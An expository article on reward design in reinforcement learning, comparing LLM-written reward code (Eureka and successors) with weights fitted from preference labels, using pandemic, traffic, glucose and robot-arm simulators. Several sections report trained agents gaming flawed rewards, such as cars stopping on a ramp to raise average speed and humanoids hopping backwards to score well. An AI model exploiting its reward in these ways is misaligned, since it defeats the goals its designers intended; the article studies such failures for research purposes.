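# Reward functions written by language models compared with reward weights learned from preferences

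## Reward functions, preferences and what it means to get them wrong

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, a reward function gives each step a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make the total as large as possible. The reward function alone defines the task, so if the one for a self-driving car leaves out passenger comfort, the car won't be trained to provide it. Much of the practical work in the field is writing reward functions and then finding their flaws.

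Engineers mostly write reward functions by hand, then train an agent, watch what it does and edit the function. Alternatively, a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, can write the function as program code from a description of the task. Engineers can also use statistical methods to fit the function to preference labels, which are judgements that one outcome is better than another. These two alternatives fail in different ways, and telling the failures apart requires some formal definitions.

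### Lockdown rules as a running example

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, built a simulated town in which an agent plays the government during a pandemic. The town in their experiments has 1,000 people and a hospital with room for 10 critical patients. People go to work, school and the shops, and infect one another there. The state is everything true of the town at a given moment. The government can't see most of it, but gets noisy test results and hospital counts. Its action each day is to tighten the rules by one stage, loosen them by one, or leave them alone, on a scale from 0 (the loosest) to 4 (the strictest). A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

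Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, write out one reward function for this simulator:

$$r = -10\,C \;-\; 0.1\left(\tfrac{s}{4}\right)^{1.5} \;-\; 0.02\,|\Delta s|$$

Here $C$ is the share of the population in critical condition, $s$ is the current stage, and $\Delta s$ is the change of stage since the previous step. Each measured quantity is a reward feature, and the number in front of it is its reward weight. Put the features in a list $\phi$ and the weights in a list $w$, and the rule becomes $r = w \cdot \phi$: multiply each feature by its weight and add up. Because the rule is linear, the return depends only on the feature totals. Sum $\phi$ over the run to get $\Phi$, and the return is $w \cdot \Phi$. (Many algorithms also discount later rewards, which changes the sums and leaves the idea alone.)

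The weights set how much one harm counts against another. With −10 on critical illness and −0.1 on the stage term, having 1% of the town critically ill for a day lowers the reward as much as a day of the strictest lockdown. Kompella and colleagues called their scale for the stages arbitrary and expected real policy makers to use actual economic costs. Three made-up runs of 192 days, each holding one stage throughout, show how much the choice of weights matters.

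| Run | Stage held | Average share critically ill | Return, weight −10 on illness | Return, weight −20 on illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 0.1% | −21.1 | −23.0 |
| Middling | 2 | 0.5% | −16.4 | −26.0 |
| Open | 0 | 2% | −38.4 | −76.8 |

With a weight of −10, the middling run is best. Doubling only that weight to −20, with the same features and town, makes the strict run best.

### Where the weights come from

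An LLM asked for a reward function returns features and weights together, typically as a short piece of Python with the weights as constants. Direct prompting uses that code without any trial runs, while other systems, such as Eureka, train an agent on it and then have the model revise it. Either way, the model has to choose between weights such as −10 and −20 for the first draft from a verbal description, and people who describe what they want don't usually say how much of one thing they would give up for another.

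The other route starts from features that someone (or some model) has already chosen, and estimates the weights. The usual fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns the gap between two returns into the probability that the labeller, meaning whoever gives the judgements, will prefer trajectory A to trajectory B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}, \qquad G_A = w \cdot \Phi_A,\quad G_B = w \cdot \Phi_B$$

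Equal returns give a probability of 0.5. A return difference of 2 gives $1/(1+e^{-2})$, about 0.88, and the gap of 4.7 between the middling and strict runs (at weight −10) gives about 0.99. So under this model, mistakes are possible, and most of them occur when the two returns are close.

To fit the weights, one looks for the $w$ that makes the observed labels least surprising. The measure of surprise is the cross-entropy loss:

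$$L(w) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\Big]$$

The label $y$ is 1 if the labeller preferred A, 0 if B, and ½ for a tie. If the current weights put A ahead by 2, a label for A adds 0.13 to the loss and a label for B adds 2.13. The fitting routine shifts the weights to reduce the total loss, and each pair contributes a shift proportional to $(y - P)(\Phi_A - \Phi_B)$, where $P$ is short for $P(A \succ B)$. If both runs in a pair have the same total for some feature, the pair doesn't change that feature's weight, so the learned weights depend heavily on which pairs the labeller sees.

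Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought this method into deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. They credit earlier researchers with learning rewards from human rankings and claim the scaling up as their own contribution. They replaced $w \cdot \phi$ with a neural network that takes observations and actions as input, and ran three processes in parallel: the agent trained on the current reward estimate, people compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of its behaviour, and a fitting routine updated the estimate from their answers. Contractors with a one- or two-sentence task description provided between 30 minutes and 5 hours of comparisons per task. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function to write.

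They also had to adjust the preference model. Plain Bradley–Terry assigns almost no chance to an error when one clip has a much higher reward than the other, but people do make mistakes on easy comparisons, so the fit assumes a 10% chance that the person answers at random. According to Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, most preference-based work since then has kept the same framework. One drawback is that the method needs the environment, or a simulator of it, throughout, because the clips come from the agent's own runs.

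### Four faults

The easiest fault to describe is a missing feature. The pandemic reward above has no term for politics, but a government that tightens the rules while hardly anyone is ill will face a backlash. A second version of the reward, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also write out, adds a penalty each time the stage goes up while the combined share of infected, critical and dead is below 0.5%. The penalty is 10 when that share is zero and shrinks to nothing as it approaches 0.5%. A day at stage 4 carries a penalty of 0.1, so one tightening with no visible infections is penalized as much as a hundred days of the strictest lockdown. An agent trained without the term has no reason to avoid the action that the second reward penalizes most.

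A wrong weight is the fault in the table, where −20 stands in for −10 and the order of two runs flips.

A reward function can also include terms that refer to nothing the environment measures. The simulated town has no variable for "public unrest", for example, so a penalty on it will either crash the program or, probably worse, be computed from some stand-in that the designer never thought about. Such terms lack what is called grounding. Even a term for true infection numbers has this problem, because the simulator keeps those numbers for evaluation and shows the government only test results.

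Finally, a reward can be right and still be hard to learn from. Suppose the agent in the pandemic task received its whole return in one lump on day 192. Every trajectory would keep its return, so the goal would be the same, but the agent would have to work out which of 192 decisions produced it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, note that current algorithms struggle with such infrequent signals, which is why designers add intermediate rewards, a practice called shaping. Careless shaping creates new loopholes. One provably safe form adds $\gamma\psi(s') - \psi(s)$ to the reward at each step, where $\psi$ is any function of the state, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an endless run, the discounted additions sum to $-\psi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state $s_0$,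 so trajectories with the same start keep their order.

Preference labels can correct a wrong weight, since the fit estimates the weights, but they can't add a feature that is missing from $\phi$. If labellers keep marking down premature lockdowns and the features can't express "premature", the fit will penalize whatever correlates with it, perhaps the stage term, and the agent will end up too lax in general. A neural network over raw observations partly avoids this problem but has many more parameters to estimate.

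### What agents do with a plausible but wrong reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied such failures systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, and later work on reward design relies heavily on three of their simulators. The pandemic simulator is the town described above, with population and infection figures based on Austin, Texas. The glucose simulator extends a patient model approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and represents a patient with type 1 diabetes who eats meals and wears a noisy sensor. Every five minutes, the agent receives the last four hours of readings and doses and decides how much insulin to give. The traffic simulator puts a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers on a highway. The agent observes its own cars and their immediate neighbours, and sets its cars' acceleration. In the best-studied layout, its cars have to merge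 from an on-ramp.

For these three and an Atari game, Pan and colleagues wrote nine rewards that differ from the intended one but that a reasonable designer might have chosen. They trained agents with neural networks of various sizes on each of the nine, then scored the agents' behaviour with the intended reward. In five of the nine cases this score fell as the networks got larger, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

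In the traffic case, the designer wants short commutes and rewards high average speed. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks earn more reward by stopping on the ramp and never merging. Average speed rises because the many cars on the highway no longer have to brake, but the people on the ramp never finish their commutes. In the pandemic case, the reward leaves out political cost, and the larger network tightens the rules well before hospitals show any sign of trouble. This keeps both intensive-care use and the average stage of restrictions low, but an elected government would find it hard to defend.

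In the glucose case, which reward is wrong depends on whose preferences count as the truth. The reward tracks the patient's health risk, but the intended goal is that of a poorer patient who wants the lowest expected bill. Larger networks reduce the risk further by giving more insulin. At about \$0.32 a unit for insulin and \$1,350 for an emergency visit, the extra insulin costs more than the visits it prevents. Many people would still prefer that agent. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the same simulator with the roles swapped, so that health is the true goal and saving money is the error.

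Pan and colleagues sort their nine rewards by type. Four have the right terms but the wrong weights, and only one of those did damage as the neural networks grew, though a second, in the Atari game, did damage when training went on for longer. The other five measure a different quantity from the intended one, omit something, or look at only part of the road network, and four of them did damage. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a general rule, and the experimenters chose how far off the weights were. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that getting the weights right is the whole problem.

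Laidlaw and colleagues trained some agents on the wrong reward and others on the true one, then compared both with a sensible starting policy. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions; for traffic, they started with a standard model of human driving. The figures are median true reward over five training runs, and closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
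| Starting policy | −2,280 | −12.3 | −72,600 |
| Trained on the wrong reward | −57,380 | −29.6 | −599,000 |
| Trained on the true reward | −930 | −2.7 | −43,400 |

In all three, the agent did worse after training on the wrong reward than it would have done with no training. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as this kind of failure. The wrong reward correlates with the true one on the starting policy's behaviour, but optimising it produces a policy that earns less true reward than the starting policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) defines misspecification, which is a weaker condition. A reward is misspecified if the best policy for it earns less true reward than the best policy for the true reward, so an agent trained on a misspecified reward can still be much better than the starting policy.

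### Judging a reward function

The obvious way to test a reward is to train an agent on it and see what the agent does. This takes a lot of time and compute, and designers who repeat it often enough end up tuning the reward to one algorithm. The result also depends on how capable the agent is. Someone who tested the average-speed reward with a small network would have seen the car merge properly and approved the reward.

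Muslimani and colleagues proposed a test in 2025 that needs no training, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). Take a set of trajectories, have a person rank them, rank them again by return under the candidate reward, and count the pairs on which the two rankings agree ($P$) and disagree ($Q$):

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$X_0$ counts the pairs that only the reward ranks as tied, and $Y_0$ counts those that only the person ranks as tied. The score runs from −1 (complete reversal) to 1 (complete agreement). The three lockdown runs make three pairs. If −10 is the true weight on illness, the true order is middling, strict, open, while the candidate with −20 gives strict, middling, open. The two orders agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so TAC is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Positive rescaling of the reward doesn't change the score, and neither does the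 safe kind of shaping if the trajectories in each pair share a starting distribution. TAC can also measure how closely two reward functions agree, with the second taking the person's place.

Their example gives a self-driving car a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten then has an expected return of 4, which beats staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked, so these reasonable-looking returns get one pair out of six wrong, for a TAC of 0.67.

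To test whether TAC scores help people choose reward functions, Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners a series of choices between two reward functions for a small grid world, in which an agent must find water before it can eat. Each participant worked with the reward functions alone, with TAC scores added, and with TAC scores plus a plot of the rankings. They picked the function that trains better agents 65% of the time with the functions alone, 93% with TAC, and 95% with TAC and the plot. With the functions alone, 55% of participants did no better than chance. Reported mental workload, on a scale of 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 with the functions alone to 1.96 with TAC and 1.83 with TAC and the plot. Participants also took about half as long with TAC, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the measured times exclude the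 time needed to produce the ranking.

The "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories came from the same task measure that was later used to judge which reward was better, so participants with TAC had indirect access to the evaluation criterion. The study shows that people can use a good ranking when they have one, but it provides little evidence about rankings from real experts who are unsure or mistaken.

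The 2026 follow-up used a human's judgements and a harder task. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight weights of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, to match one expert's preferences. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the tuner had seen TAC scores and 20% when the tuner had not. With six people in one group and five in the other, the standard errors are close to 0.2 and the result is only just significant (p = 0.042, one-sided). Participants changed the weights more than 40 times on average, so Muslimani and colleagues also tried fitting the weights automatically to the expert's 148 labels. Agents landed 50% of the time when the weights were fitted with a cross-entropy loss and 70% with a smoothed version of TAC as the loss, a difference well within the noise. Fitting the weights worked about as well as tuning them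 by hand with TAC scores, and both fell well short of the game's standard reward, which gives 100% landings.

A ranking score can also miss errors because it covers only the trajectories in the sample. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a sample from one region of behaviour can hide misalignment elsewhere. In the on-ramp example, human drivers hardly ever stop on the ramp forever, so among trajectories of ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes and the speed reward looks fine. Laidlaw and colleagues find that, in every environment they test, the wrong reward correlates with the true one on the starting policy's behaviour, but the correlation breaks down once an agent optimises the wrong reward.

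TAC also counts every pair the same, whether the swapped trajectories are nearly equal or one of them is a catastrophe. Suppose a candidate reward ranks 500 trajectories perfectly, except that it moves the worst one to the top. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are out of order, so TAC is 0.992, but an agent trained on this reward will reproduce the worst trajectory if it can. Training pushes an agent towards the top of the ranking, so an error there does far more harm than the same error in the middle. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, see it as an advantage that TAC covers the ranking of all trajectories and not just the highest-ranked ones, which seems a fair defence when reward functions have to be compared and training is too expensive. TAC also doesn't measure whether an agent can learn from the reward at all, so the lump-sum pandemic reward, given once on the last day,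 would get a perfect 1.

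## Eureka: reward code written by a language model and revised after training runs

Testing whether an agent can learn from a reward function requires training an agent on it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automates this test. OpenAI's GPT-4 writes a batch of reward functions, and the system trains an agent on each one. The system then picks the function whose agent does best, sends GPT-4 a report on the training, and asks for a better reward function.

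### One round of the loop

The first prompt contains a short description of the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and some of the simulator's source code. A script extracts the part of the code that computes the agent's observations, so GPT-4 gets the names and types of the variables that a reward could use. The prompt includes instructions to use no other inputs and to return the value of each reward term as well as the total. It contains no template and no sample rewards from other tasks.

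GPT-4 answers this prompt 16 times. Some of the answers crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. The system then trains a policy on each working reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scores the policy with a fitness function, which measures success at the task itself. For the running humanoid, fitness is the distance gained per step. For a robot arm that opens a cabinet, it is 1 if the cabinet is open far enough and 0 otherwise. In symbols, the search looks for

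$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\; F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that training in simulator $M$ produces from reward $R$, and $F$ is the fitness function. There is no correct reward in this formula to compare $R$ with. A reward is good if training on it leads to a policy with high fitness.

The best of the 16 rewards goes into the next prompt with a "reward reflection". This is a text summary that lists the value of each reward term at regular points during training, with its maximum, mean and minimum, next to the fitness at the same points. The prompt also gives the language model some rules of thumb. If success stays near zero, the model should rewrite the whole reward. If a term hardly changes, training can't improve it as written, so the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one term is much larger than the rest, the model should bring it into range.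 After five rounds, the system returns the reward with the highest fitness found.

In one of the printed examples, a reward for the humanoid, the speed term rose from 1 to 235 during training while the posture term stayed between 3.0 and 3.3. GPT-4 identified the flat posture term, put larger constants into both terms to bring their values closer, and added a penalty on energy use. At the same speed and posture, the speed term would be about 3 and the posture term about 1.1 under the new reward. Fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37. The fitness score alone wouldn't have shown which term to change. When Ma and colleagues removed the term-by-term report, the average normalised score on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6%.

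### Three kinds of edit

Ma and colleagues illustrate the revisions with a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. The first draft, as printed, amounts to

$$r = e^{-20\,d_{\text{rot}}} + d_{\text{finger}}$$

Here $d_{\text{rot}}$ is zero when the object is on target and grows with the angle between them, and $d_{\text{finger}}$ is the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip. After several edits, the reward is

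$$r = 0.5\,e^{-30\,d_{\text{rot}}} + 0.3\,e^{-10\,d_{\text{finger}}} - 0.2\,p(\omega)$$

where $\omega$ is how fast the object rotates, and $p(\omega)$ is $e^{-5(\omega-0.5)}$ when $\omega$ is above 0.5 and zero otherwise.

The simplest kind of edit changes a constant. When the object is 30 degrees off target, the agent receives 0.71 of the full rotation reward with 20 in the exponent and 0.60 with 30, so with 30 it gains more by correcting the remaining error. GPT-4 can also change the form of a term. The first draft added the fingertip distance to the reward, which rewarded the hand for keeping its fingers away from the object, whereas the exponential version rewards it for keeping them close. The third kind of edit adds a term, here the penalty on rotation speed, and the new total also gives each term a weight.

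The new penalty looks like a mistake. It is largest just above the threshold, where $p$ is close to 1, and shrinks as the object spins faster. At a speed of 1.5, $p$ is 0.007, so fast spinning is barely penalized. In a second printed example for the same kind of task, GPT-4 added a penalty of the same form with different constants and explained that it would discourage large rotation speeds. Fitness still rose from 9.29 to 10.43, though that could be noise, since each candidate gets only one training run. Either way, selection by fitness doesn't check whether a term's effect matches its name.

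### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, from a cart that balances a pole to pairs of five-fingered hands that throw objects, unscrew bottle caps and pour from a kettle. They compared Eureka's rewards with the original ones, written by the researchers who designed the tasks. According to their abstract, Eureka beats the human experts on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%.

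The 83% includes ties. In the results section, Ma and colleagues count the tasks on which Eureka did at least as well as the human reward, which were 24 of 29 (all nine in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other). The normalised score is 0 for an agent trained directly on the fitness function and 1 for an agent trained on the human reward. A few tasks had extreme scores, including 11.98 for one cabinet-opening reward, so they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

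Each search took 80 training runs, in five rounds of 16 candidates, and less than a day on eight A100 graphics processors. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so one final reward can take up to 400 trained policies. Later work often counts only a single search when comparing methods. *MLREF* (2026), for example, puts Eureka's training budget at 80 runs. The human designers presumably went through some trial and error too, but nobody recorded how much.

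The first drafts performed worse on average than the human-written rewards, but the revised ones performed better. To check whether the improvement came only from more attempts, Ma and colleagues compared the best of 32 first drafts with the result of two rounds of 16. The two rounds did better in both benchmarks, and the team concluded that revision is indispensable.

Later evidence that revision helps is less clear. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R2E*, report that success at removing a pen cap rises from 0.39 after one round of their own method to 0.90 after five, but five rounds also use 80 candidates instead of 16. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study from Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, holds the total fixed and varies how the candidates are divided into rounds. When it ran Eureka with 80 candidates on ten tabletop tasks for a robot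 arm, a single round without feedback did at least as well on average as five rounds of 16. With only 16 candidates in total, the division made no difference on seven tasks, and a single round was worst on three of the harder ones. The study's main experiments use Claude Opus 5, whose first drafts are probably much better than GPT-4's were. Revision seems to help when the task is hard for the model and there are few attempts, which is a weaker claim than the original one.

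Eureka's rewards are also quite different from the human ones. Ma and colleagues computed both rewards on every step of a training run and measured the correlation. It was mostly weak, tended to be lower on harder tasks, and was negative in a few cases. One reward for the rotating hand had a correlation of −0.26 with the human reward and a normalised score of 1.45. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that Eureka discovers new principles of reward design, but low correlation alone isn't enough evidence for that, because two rewards can differ at every step and still have the same best policy, as can happen with potential-based shaping.

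*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures the distance between reward functions after removing differences due to shaping. On the tabletop tasks, Eureka's rewards are about 0.2 from the benchmark's human-written reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Further rounds rarely bring them closer. Across four methods and ten tasks, the distance fell significantly in one case of 40 and rose in ten. The distance also had almost no correlation with how well the trained agents did.

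### What the fitness function supplies

Eureka needs a simulator fast enough for hundreds of training runs and a fitness function that the designer trusts. It writes a separate reward for training because many fitness functions are 0 until the agent succeeds, which makes them as hard to learn from as the lump-sum pandemic reward. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, agents trained directly on the cabinet score never learned to open the cabinet. Agents trained on the human-written reward scored 0.12 out of 1, and those trained on the best LLM-written reward scored 1.

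The fitness function is also the main check that reward terms measure what they should, because an error such as giving the fingertip distance the wrong sign doesn't crash the program. The search drops a faulty term if a reward without it produces a fitter policy, so it only corrects faults that lower fitness. If a robot should avoid jerky movements but the fitness function measures only speed, the search doesn't favor rewards for including a smoothness term. A feature missing from the fitness function is therefore likely to be missing from the final reward too, or to be there only by luck.

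When the task description and the fitness function disagree, Eureka's search follows the fitness function. The official descriptions of some door tasks seem to swap opening and closing. For DoorOpenInward, the text passed to GPT-4 describes closing an open door, but the fitness function gives 1 when the door handles are more than 0.5 apart, which is consistent with an open door. A reward that followed the description would score zero, and the search would discard it.

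Eureka therefore shows that a language model can find a learnable reward for a goal that someone has already written down. It does not address how to find out what the goal is or how much weight to give each part of it. To run Eureka on the lockdown simulator, the designer would already have to have chosen between −10 and −20, because the method needs a fitness function that weighs days of lockdown against critical illness.

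Ma and colleagues recognise that the fitness function may not match what people want, and they ran one experiment without it. In each round, a person watched the humanoid run and typed comments in everyday language, which replaced the automatic report, and GPT-4 wrote one new reward. They then showed 20 other people videos of this humanoid and of the one with the highest fitness. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, which had lower fitness and ran a little slower but had a safer and more stable gait.

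Another experiment started the search from human-written rewards. On the kettle task, the human reward led to a success rate of 0.11, and one round of revision raised it to 0.91. Eureka suggests that people usually know which variables matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. If so, it would make sense for people to choose the features and a machine to work out the formula, though the experiment still used the fitness function to decide which formula was best.

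### Templates and human feedback in earlier systems

Two systems from earlier in 2023 got the goal from other places. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, had engineers write the reward terms in advance and let GPT-4 fill in the numbers. The reward has the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from a target $\psi_i$, such as a body height. The function $n_i$ turns this gap into a non-negative penalty, and $w_i$ is its weight. GPT-4 first completes a template that describes the motion in words, then translates the description into code that sets the weights and targets. A planner uses this reward to recompute the robot's next movements at every moment, so there's no policy to train, and the user can watch the result and type a correction. The system reliably handled 90% of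 17 tasks for a four-legged robot and a robot hand, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 combined ready-made skills.

With this design, engineers make sure that every term refers to something the simulator measures, but GPT-4 can't add a term they didn't think of. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a version of the method performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks but much worse on two-handed ones. However, their version gave all the terms equal weight, whereas GPT-4 chooses the weights in the original method.

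In *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote the whole reward as code from a compact summary of the simulator that an expert had prepared. It rewrote code that crashed, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero, but it did not search over candidate rewards. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, agents trained on these rewards did about as well as agents trained on expert rewards, or better.

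To improve a reward, a person watched a video of the trained agent and said what was wrong. When asked to make a four-legged robot lie down, the system trained one to lie on its back. The user said which way up the body should be, and the next reward fixed it. More search could not have settled this, because the instruction was ambiguous and only the user knew what it meant. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to almost 100%, but only when the first draft of the reward was reasonably good. The researchers acted as the user, so it's unclear how well this works for other people.

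### Better searches

Most later systems keep Eureka's loop but change how the search uses its attempts. Eureka bases each new batch on the best reward from the round just finished, so after a bad round the next one starts from a worse reward. Chang and colleagues keep a pool of the five best rewards from all rounds and give the language model three roles: proposing unusual new terms, cautiously repairing the best reward so far, and combining two good rewards. The first role produces 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none by the fifth.

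They report an average normalised score of 2.49 on six tasks, compared with 1.46 for Eureka and 2.15 for RF-Agent, which organises the search as a tree. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max wrote the rewards, with 80 candidates for each method. Scores on each task have no upper limit, and the cabinet task dominates the averages because the human reward does so badly there that opening the cabinet every time scores 8.1. Without that task, the differences are much smaller.

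| Method | Average over six tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

R²E still ranks first on all six tasks, but its typical gain over Eureka is closer to 20% than to the 70% from the full average.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives a reason to be cautious about such comparisons in general. The study put 14 methods into common code and compared six of them (R²E was not among them) on 21 robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward and nearly the same training budget for all but one. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards, did best overall. None of the others consistently beat the rest. The study also switched 30 individual design choices on and off, and only four clearly helped:

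- keeping the last four exchanges in the prompt
- summarising the feedback
- using task success as the fitness function
- testing each policy as it was when it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end of training.

One method, CARD, trains a single candidate per round and used about a tenth as much simulation as the others. It did worse than they did, but by less than the difference in simulation would suggest.

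### Doing without the search, or without the score

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, drop the search altogether. In a single exchange, GPT-4o splits the task into subtasks such as "grasp object", writes code that works out from the state which subtask the agent is on, and writes a function $\Phi(s)$ for how far the whole task has progressed. The reward is

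$$r = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + b\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{success}]$$

where $b$ is a bonus and the last factor is 1 if the new state $s'$ meets the task's success condition. The first two terms are the safe kind of shaping, with progress as the function of the state, so a bad progress function can make learning slow or even make it fail, but it can't change the goal.

On two hard tasks, picking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, agents trained this way succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The baselines, which included Text2Reward and the expert-written rewards, stayed under 15%. Zhang and colleagues didn't run Eureka, so the result doesn't show how a search with 80 attempts would compare.

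They also tried rewarding the agent with $\Phi$ itself at every step. The success rate rose at first and then fell, while the total reward kept going up, probably because an agent can collect a high progress reward repeatedly by staying close to the goal without reaching it. The difference $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ rewards the agent for making progress and not for standing still. As in Eureka, the simulator has to supply the test for success, so the goal is known in advance.

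Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to replace the score with ratings from a language model. Their system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks. GPT-5 then views videos of each trained agent, rates every subtask from 0 to 1 and describes what went wrong. RDA uses the average rating to choose which reward to keep. In one task, a humanoid robot must walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Eureka's reward produced a robot that threw the package. RDA's robot first pushed the package with its torso, which satisfied the benchmark's success test, and over the following rounds RDA revised the reward to require both hands on the box. On four humanoid tasks, the average rating for following the instruction was 0.70 for RDA and 0.47 for Eureka, though RDA's success rate was slightly lower. The final ratings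 came from GPT-4.1, another language model, which may overlook the same things as GPT-5.

How well a model can judge from pictures depends on the task. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated videos of trained agents. Their ratings of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on the tabletop tasks, but only at 0.36 on tasks in which a robot assists a patient and 0.26 on humanoid tasks. Contact force and exact speed are hard to see in a video, probably for models as well as people.

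The benchmark scores were also flawed. Of 67 policies trained for the humanoid tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then hand-wrote two simple programs that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well. In the itch-scratching task, one high-scoring policy at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

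## Faults found in LLM-written rewards: missing safety terms and unstable rankings

If Eureka's fitness function doesn't measure safety, nothing in its search favors keeping a safety term. The task description probably omits safety too, because people rarely say that a robot shouldn't crush what it picks up. A few recent studies have measured what else agents do when they succeed on LLM-written rewards.

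### Success by rough handling

Two students on a Stanford reinforcement learning course made this the subject of their final project. They used a simulated robot arm and two tasks: carrying an object to a target, and sliding an object to a target. They chose to regard the carried object as fragile. OpenAI's GPT-4o received a description of each task with the available state variables, and wrote a reward in one attempt. With $d$ for the distance in metres from the object to the target and $a$ for the arm's action, the two rewards were

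$$r_{\text{carry}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d < 0.05 \\ -d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad r_{\text{slide}} = -d - 0.01\,\lVert a \rVert$$

Neither has a term for jerky motion, contact force or a dropped object, though the sliding reward includes a small penalty on large actions.

The students trained agents for 500,000 steps and tested each for 100 episodes. They measured how often the agent succeeded, how often the arm's action exceeded a size limit, and how often the action changed by more than a set amount between steps, which they call jerk. They repeated this with rewards revised as in Eureka and with three safeguards: taking the lowest of three LLM-written rewards at every step, penalizing the agent for straying from a reference policy, and subtracting "physics" penalties for large actions, jerk and events such as drops. All figures are percentages.

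| Training | Carry: success | Carry: large actions | Carry: jerk | Slide: success | Slide: large actions | Slide: jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from one attempt | 37 | 34.1 | 31.8 | 14 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Revised reward | 52 | 15.5 | 24.4 | 64 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| Lowest of three rewards | 4 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 52 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Reference policy | 93 | 23.3 | 57.5 | 58 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| Physics penalties | 3 | 59.2 | 0.1 | 62 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

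On the carrying task, choosing by success rate would have selected the jerkiest agent. On the sliding task, revising the reward raised success from 14% to 64% but also increased jerk.

Adding the missing physics penalties cut jerk by two thirds in the sliding task while barely lowering success. At the same weight, the penalties sharply lowered success at carrying. A weight ten times smaller gave 27% success at carrying but lowered success at sliding to 47%, and a weight ten times larger brought sliding to zero. So a designer who notices that a safety term is missing still has to find its weight, and a weight that suits one task can be badly wrong for another.

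The students single out the first sliding reward as misaligned because an episode's total reward correlated only weakly with success (0.28, against 0.87 after revision). The reward has no success bonus. It subtracts 0.06 per step when the object is 6 cm from the target and 0.04 when it is 4 cm away, although only the 4 cm position counts as success. The agent would still earn the most by bringing the object all the way to the target, so the low success rate may mean that the reward was hard to learn from rather than that it described the wrong goal.

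This coursework covers two tasks and reports no error bars across training runs. The simulation had no realistic force sensing, so the safety figures describe the commands sent to the arm and don't directly measure damage to a fragile object. We can't infer from this work how often LLM-written rewards omit safety terms.

Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence of the same fault, using a newer model (GPT-5) and three training seeds per task. In their package task, a robot pushed the box with its torso and got it to the target every time, but its rating for following the instruction was only 0.30 out of 1. The rating rose to 0.68 over the next rounds, while the rating for Eureka's reward reached only 0.28.

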